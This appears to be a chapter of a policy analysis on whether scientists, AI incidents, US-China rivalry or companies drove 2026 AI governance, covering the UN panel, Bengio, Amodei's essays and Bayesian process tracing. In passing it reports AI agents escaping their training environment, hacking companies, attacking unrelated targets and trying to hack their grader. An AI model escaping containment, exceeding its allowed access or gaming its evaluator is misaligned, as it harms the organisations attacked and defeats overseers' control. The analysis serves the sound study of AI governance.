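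The options were also vague. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" could cover anything from chatbots that harm children to human extinction. Someone worried about loss of control might have chosen "transparency, accountability, and human oversight" instead. The form also asked about priorities for "active engagement by your entity", which encouraged respondents to choose subjects they could work on. The OECD (2026) said its selection reflected what it could contribute.

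The consultation shows that safety of any kind was not the most common priority among the governments that replied. It does not compare AI scientists with the states that build frontier AI. The other groups included companies and campaigners, and anyone could send in a submission. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and good reason to fear being left behind, so their answers are weak evidence of the US or Chinese government's priorities. The US representative in Geneva emphasised adoption and economic growth.

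The outcome of the meeting reflected governments' priorities more than the scientists' warnings. In the excerpt published by the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the diplomats who chaired the Dialogue describe growing agreement on AI's promise for development and on the gaps between countries in infrastructure and skills. The European Union did endorse the scientists' role. Its statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), argued that political debate was outpacing the evidence and that only rigorous, independent research could support good decisions. But the EU had passed its AI Act before the panel existed, so the panel cannot have persuaded it to regulate.

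### Bengio at the Security Council

On 23 September Bengio addressed the UN Security Council and made the kind of recommendations that his panel avoids. He said governments should license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and require developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy. He accused a handful of companies and countries of "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate", according to his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*.

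He had been open about this side of his work at the July launch, where he told reporters that he and Ressa were active in policy debates outside the UN. He also said he was agnostic about whether AI would soon begin to improve itself rapidly. In September he called the dangers "real and imminent", though he still described the future as uncertain. He may have changed his emphasis because of new evidence, since he opened that speech with recent cases in which AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks.

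In Haas's theory, experts are supposed to have a policy aim, so advocacy does not disqualify Bengio from an epistemic community, but it does make it harder for him to act as a neutral assessor. The rule against recommendations separates evidence from policy in the panel's documents, but Bengio leads the panel, chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped found IDAIS and asks governments to require licensing. An official who opposes licensing has an easy reason to distrust all of this work. Other members can limit his influence on the text, but outsiders cannot check how well they do so without the records of deliberation that Tucker and colleagues want.

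Sherwood Rowland campaigned for controls on CFCs and also served on the 1988 ozone panel. His opinions did little damage to the credibility of the panel's main finding because it rested on measurements that other scientists, including DuPont's, could examine.

### The ozone assessments

The AI assessments resemble the ozone assessment that NASA, UN agencies and others published before the Montreal Protocol, when governments had not yet agreed to any limits. The protocol then gave assessments a formal purpose by requiring governments to review its controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels before each review.

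| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | Ozone panels under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Governments' part | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint the members | Convene the panels |
| Timetable | Two full editions, about a year apart | Annual, with shorter briefs in between | At least every four years |
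| Decision it informs | None in particular | Discussion at the Global Dialogue | Whether to change legal limits |

The ozone panels report to governments that have already promised to act and need to know whether they are doing enough. The AI assessments do not feed into a comparable decision. The Global Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the General Assembly had authorised only one more session, although the panel has a three-year term.

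One of the ozone panels also advises on technology and costs, so governments can learn whether a substitute for a banned chemical works and what it would cost. The AI assessments review safety techniques, but their writers have no proven method to recommend for controlling much more capable systems. The assessments also depend on companies for evidence. Public agencies ran the satellites and ground stations that measured ozone, whereas only developers can see how most people use their AI systems. Ressa said at the launch that everyone else "gets what they choose to share".

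## Whether incidents, rivalry or companies explain the change better

In 2026 the American government set up a process for testing frontier AI for hacking ability, and agreed with China to talk about AI incidents. Scientists had been asking for measures of this kind since 2023, but any of three other developments could have moved governments without their help. AI models had got out of test environments and into real companies' computers, the United States and China were competing for the lead in AI, and the heads of the leading American companies had begun to call for a slowdown.

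Each explanation predicts something different about when policy should change and what it should contain.

| Explanation | When policy should change | What the policy should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists persuaded officials | After long contact with scientists, with or without an incident | Proposals that few others were making, including costly ones |
| Events alarmed officials | Soon after an incident or a jump in capability, even in governments the scientists had not reached | Measures against the danger that has just appeared |
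| Rivalry decides | When relations between the powers change, or one gains on the other | Nothing that could cost a state its lead |
| Companies persuaded officials | After executives lobby or change their position | Measures that suit the companies or burden their competitors |

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* says similar reports followed about Google's Gemini and about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Models' hacking ability had already jumped in the spring, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model.

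American policy fits the events explanation well. Executive Order 14409 came two months after the Mythos restriction and dealt mainly with hacking, although scientists had spent three years warning officials about loss of control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes several agencies competing to lead the resulting tests.

Congress also seems to have reacted to events. Justin Hendrix, who edits the website Tech Policy Press, told a panel on 11 September that lawmakers were rapidly putting out bills, some in response to headlines. The headlines he reads out in Hendrix (2026), *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, include one about a senator questioning OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Bengio had given a Senate committee much the same warning in 2023, but it didn't produce a law. Another headline, however, was about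 AI researchers joining calls for a slowdown, so lawmakers were reading about incidents and warnings in the same weeks.

The talks with China are harder to explain. In June Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing. This does not show that the July incidents changed his mind, because he had announced a protocol with China in May and so already held both views before the incidents.

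The list of dangers did change. In May, Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that by early October he was saying the talks had also covered uncontrolled AI agents. The events explanation predicts this kind of addition.

Bessent also credited an incident with changing minds in Beijing. He told Brown that China's leaders had realised how powerful the technology was partly because Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent was in the talks, but he was describing another government's thinking. The story also suited him, because he complained in the same interview that Chinese models were nearly as powerful as American ones and had no guardrails. The summer's incidents also cannot explain much of what China had already said. Xi called for measures to forestall loss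 of control on 17 July, before most of the incidents became public.

Officials can also interpret an incident in several ways. When one company's software breaks into another company's servers, they might see a crime, a bug, one firm's carelessness or an early sign of loss of control. They need a reason beyond the incident itself to see it as a sign of loss of control, and safety researchers had been offering one for years.

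### Kalish's thesis about rivalry

In his William & Mary thesis, *Existential Risk*, Daniel Kalish (2025) uses the theory of epistemic communities to examine why an international coalition of researchers and advocates failed to gain lasting influence on policy in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He grants that the coalition had many of the attributes of an epistemic community, but argues that great-power competition limited what it could achieve.

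By his account, the Biden administration in the United States was receptive to safety regulation at first, but political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a return to strategic thinking about the technology then undid much of this. The Chinese state supported ethical principles for AI and gave experts a place in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first. He concludes that even a robust community can be "structurally sidelined" when its agenda conflicts with a state's ideas of power and technological dominance.

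Events in the first year after his study mostly support him. Trump revoked the American reporting duty in January 2025, and Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about safety. The evidence from China is more mixed. The Carnegie Endowment found that the government increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model that January, but also that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks.

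Rivalry explains well what governments refused to do in 2026. The United States and China have agreed to nothing that would slow either of them down. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the Trump administration rejected calls from industry to slow down, citing the race with China. Trump said during the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to the news report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks that prepared the incident channel (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By November new American curbs on AI chips were straining the truce between the two countries, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), an analysis by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

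Rivalry explains the timing less well, because it had not eased when the governments agreed to talk. If competition were enough to keep them from discussing the subject, an agreement then would have been unlikely. On 8 September American agencies accused Chinese companies of a malicious campaign to copy American models, and less than three weeks later the two presidents announced a dialogue.

A defender of Kalish could reply that states set up hotlines because they are rivals. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two governments have no shared criteria for reporting an AI incident, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A state that cared only about its own security would want to prevent that mistake.

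The reply is reasonable, but it makes the rivalry explanation harder to test, because rivalry can then account for both cooperation and refusal. Under a stricter version, rivals would accept measures against accidents and reject any measure that could make them lose their position. The record so far fits this version. An agreement to cap the computing power used in training, or to let foreign inspectors into data centres, would refute it.

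"Sidelined" also describes the scientists' influence on policy better than it describes their collaboration. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, an essay from a 2026 contest, argues that policy cooperation broke down under Trump while research cooperation intensified. Its examples include IDAIS, Concordia AI and a shared glossary of AI terms from a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. The Washington summit has since revived some of the policy cooperation. The growth in joint research does not count against Kalish's claim, which is about policy. Even a network that influenced only its own members could have produced more papers and glossaries.

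Kalish did not study Britain, whose government does not expect to dominate AI, so a warning about loss of control does not threaten a national lead there. The warning has lasted longer in Britain, where a government institute still gives it under its third prime minister. The rivalry explanation would predict this, though Britain also had unusually well-placed advisers in 2023.

### Amodei's essay

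On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes AI more capable (Amodei 2026). He gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

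Amodei proposes starting with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, though he does not ask anyone to stop training models. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

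He did not support a pause in 2023 because, he says, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so nobody could have made good use of the extra time. By his own account, he came to support one because of faster progress and an incident, not because of the open letter asking for a pause. But he had also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, so he already believed that AI could cause a catastrophe, and events changed his view of what to do about it.

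Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that is ahead loses less from a slowdown than one that is behind. This commercial interest does not make the warning false. DuPont also stood to profit from the CFC rules it came to support.

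### How the two governments replied

The next day, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Bessent was equally unmoved when asked later about executives who feared losing control of their models, telling Brown, "Well, then they should slow down."

Beijing objected mainly to what the essay said about China. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The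 state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

The same day, Chinese regulators released the third version of their AI safety framework, in which they warned that self-improving AI might outpace human control, the first of Amodei's two concerns. When Bloomberg then asked the ministry to clarify its position, Guo gave a milder answer. He said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*, 2026). He added that no country or enterprise could solve the problem alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). China's officials could evidently accept a warning about loss of control while rejecting the company that gave it and the conditions it attached.

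The essay came too late to explain the dialogue, which the two governments had been arranging since May. Companies had more success in June, when Trump signed a weaker order on testing after technology leaders reportedly telephoned him. But in September he refused when executives wanted the industry to slow down. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that companies persuade this administration more easily when they ask it to do less.

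Companies also helped persuade Washington that it was in a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement in which the technology executive Alexandr Wang told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. When the White House rejected a slowdown because of China, it was repeating an argument that much of the industry had made. Rivalry and company influence are therefore hard to separate as explanations.

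American companies are also poorly placed to spread concern about AI catastrophe in China. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely in September 2026. Liu expects AI to match his skills within a year and feels trapped in a "cruel arms race". He still wants frontier AI to be open and cheap because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. He shares some of the Western researchers' fears but draws the opposite conclusion about who should have the technology.

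AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* argues that Western authors have more impact on Chinese discussions than they may think. It examines how Chinese online media covered four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. One of them calls for a vast American project to preserve US dominance, so Chinese readers get the warning together with a plan to keep their country behind. The IDAIS statements do not have this problem, because Chinese scientists sign them and they do not call for containing China. That should make the scientists more persuasive than Amodei in Beijing, although no public document shows that officials there preferred the scientists' version.

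Scientists can also influence governments through companies. In November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026) goes through them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The Oxford IDAIS group had asked for independent audits three years earlier, and an Anthropic researcher has signed an IDAIS statement. If Congress passed an auditing law, Anthropic and the scientists could both plausibly claim credit for it.

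### Governments choose their experts

A government may follow its advisers' recommendations closely without having been persuaded by them, because it chose the advisers. Trump opposes stricter regulation, and according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he has consulted Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the most advanced AI chips. Sunak gave Ian Hogarth a post two months after Hogarth warned in print of "God-like AI". Each leader may have picked somebody he already agreed with, in which case the adviser got access because of the leader's opinion and did not cause it.

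Governments may act after hearing from worried scientists without being influenced by them. Suppose that five of ten governments already fear an AI catastrophe. Those five invite such scientists to advise them and begin testing models, while the other five do neither. The scientists would seem to have caused the testing, even though the five governments would have begun it anyway.

The same doubt applies to experts who speak in public. ABC News reports that on 15 September Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Bessent put his proposal to Chinese officials five days later. Cui probably would not have said this if the leadership had objected, so his speech is better evidence of what Beijing already allowed than of what changed its mind.

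Researchers can reduce the problem by looking for experts whom a leader did not choose for their views on catastrophe. Burnham inherited the AI Security Institute from two earlier prime ministers, so the problem affects its warning to him less than it affects Hogarth's appointment, though Burnham chose to publish the warning. Zheng Nanning had not spoken publicly about frontier AI safety before he lectured to the Politburo, so the party probably did not choose him for his views on catastrophe, but nobody outside the meeting knows what he said.

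Several people close to the AI safety field helped shape American policy under Biden but lost their access under Trump, whose advisers were hostile to the field. The government still returned to testing frontier AI with an order in June 2026, and no public record shows scientists shaping the order. This suggests the government can become concerned about frontier AI without those experts.

### How much a claim of credit is worth

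Process tracing can use Bayes' rule, a formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A 25 percent probability means odds of 1 to 3, because the claim is true in one case for every three in which it is false. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

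Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25 percent chance that unofficial talks caused an agreement between two governments, and then a participant in the talks claims credit for it. If the talks did cause the agreement, the probability of such a claim might be 90 percent. If they did not, it might still be 60 percent, because participants value their work and saw only part of the story. The claim is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the talks caused the agreement, so the odds that they did rise from 1:3 to 1.5:3, or from 25 percent to about 33 percent.

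An official record that named the talks as the source of the agreement would be far more convincing. Governments seldom write such things down, so the researcher might put the probability of finding one at only 0.3 if the talks were the cause, and at 0.03 if they were not. The ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 3, and the probability that the talks were the cause rises to 77 percent.

All the numbers here are illustrative. The table also shows what the researcher should conclude if each kind of evidence failed to appear.

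| Evidence | Probability if the talks caused the agreement | Probability if they did not | Ratio | Probability that they caused it, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A participant claims credit | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 33% |
| No participant claims credit | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 8% |
| An official record names the talks | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 77% |
| No official record names them | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 19% |

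With these numbers, participants' silence would be more informative than their claims, because people who had brought about an agreement would seldom keep quiet about it. If the researcher can read the files, the lack of a record lowers the probability only a little, since such records are rare. If the archives are closed, as they are for nearly all the US-China talks on AI, failing to find a record means almost nothing.

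If both the claim and the record existed and were independent, the researcher could multiply the two ratios and reach 83 percent. The record would add much less if the official who wrote it had already heard the participant's version.

General Shanahan's statement that years of quiet dialogue made the 2024 nuclear agreement possible is a participant's claim, so it should raise a researcher's confidence somewhat but not settle the question. Bessent's story about Kimi calls for the same caution, because a treasury secretary who wanted Beijing to restrain its open models might have told the story even if the incident had changed no minds there.

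### Events and a prepared network

Haas expected crises to send officials in search of advice, so one explanation can include both events and experts. On this account, an incident makes officials willing to act, and a network of experts that has prepared beforehand tells them what the incident means and what to do. Similarly, the ozone hole made governments more willing to accept limits that experts had already been working on.

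The account fits best in Britain, where a cyberattack probably made Burnham more willing to listen and the AI Security Institute provided the warning about loss of control.

Several findings would refute the combined account. The network would not be needed to explain the change if governments that had no contact with it interpreted the same incidents the same way and adopted the same measures. Bessent's remark about uncontrolled agents might be an example, but company executives had been warning his government about such agents, and some of their companies' staff belong to the network. The account would also fail if drafts showed that intelligence agencies or companies had supplied the interpretation without drawing on the scientists' work. If governments adopted the scientists' more demanding proposals during a period without incidents, the incidents would not be needed to explain the change,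 and the scientists would deserve more credit.

The content of a policy can also be evidence against the epistemic-community account. Governments have obvious reasons to set up a reporting channel after incidents and to test for hacking ability after seeing a model that hacks. American policy in 2026 contains little beyond these measures, so events and security agencies could explain most of it. China's latest framework goes further and addresses loss of control, but nobody has shown who wrote those passages.

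A legal limit on how far AI may improve itself would be a better test of the combined account. No accident has yet made governments address the subject, and safety researchers were writing about it long before Amodei proposed such a limit. If a government adopted one soon after an unrelated incident, and its drafts cited the researchers' work, the combined account would have passed a test it could easily have failed.
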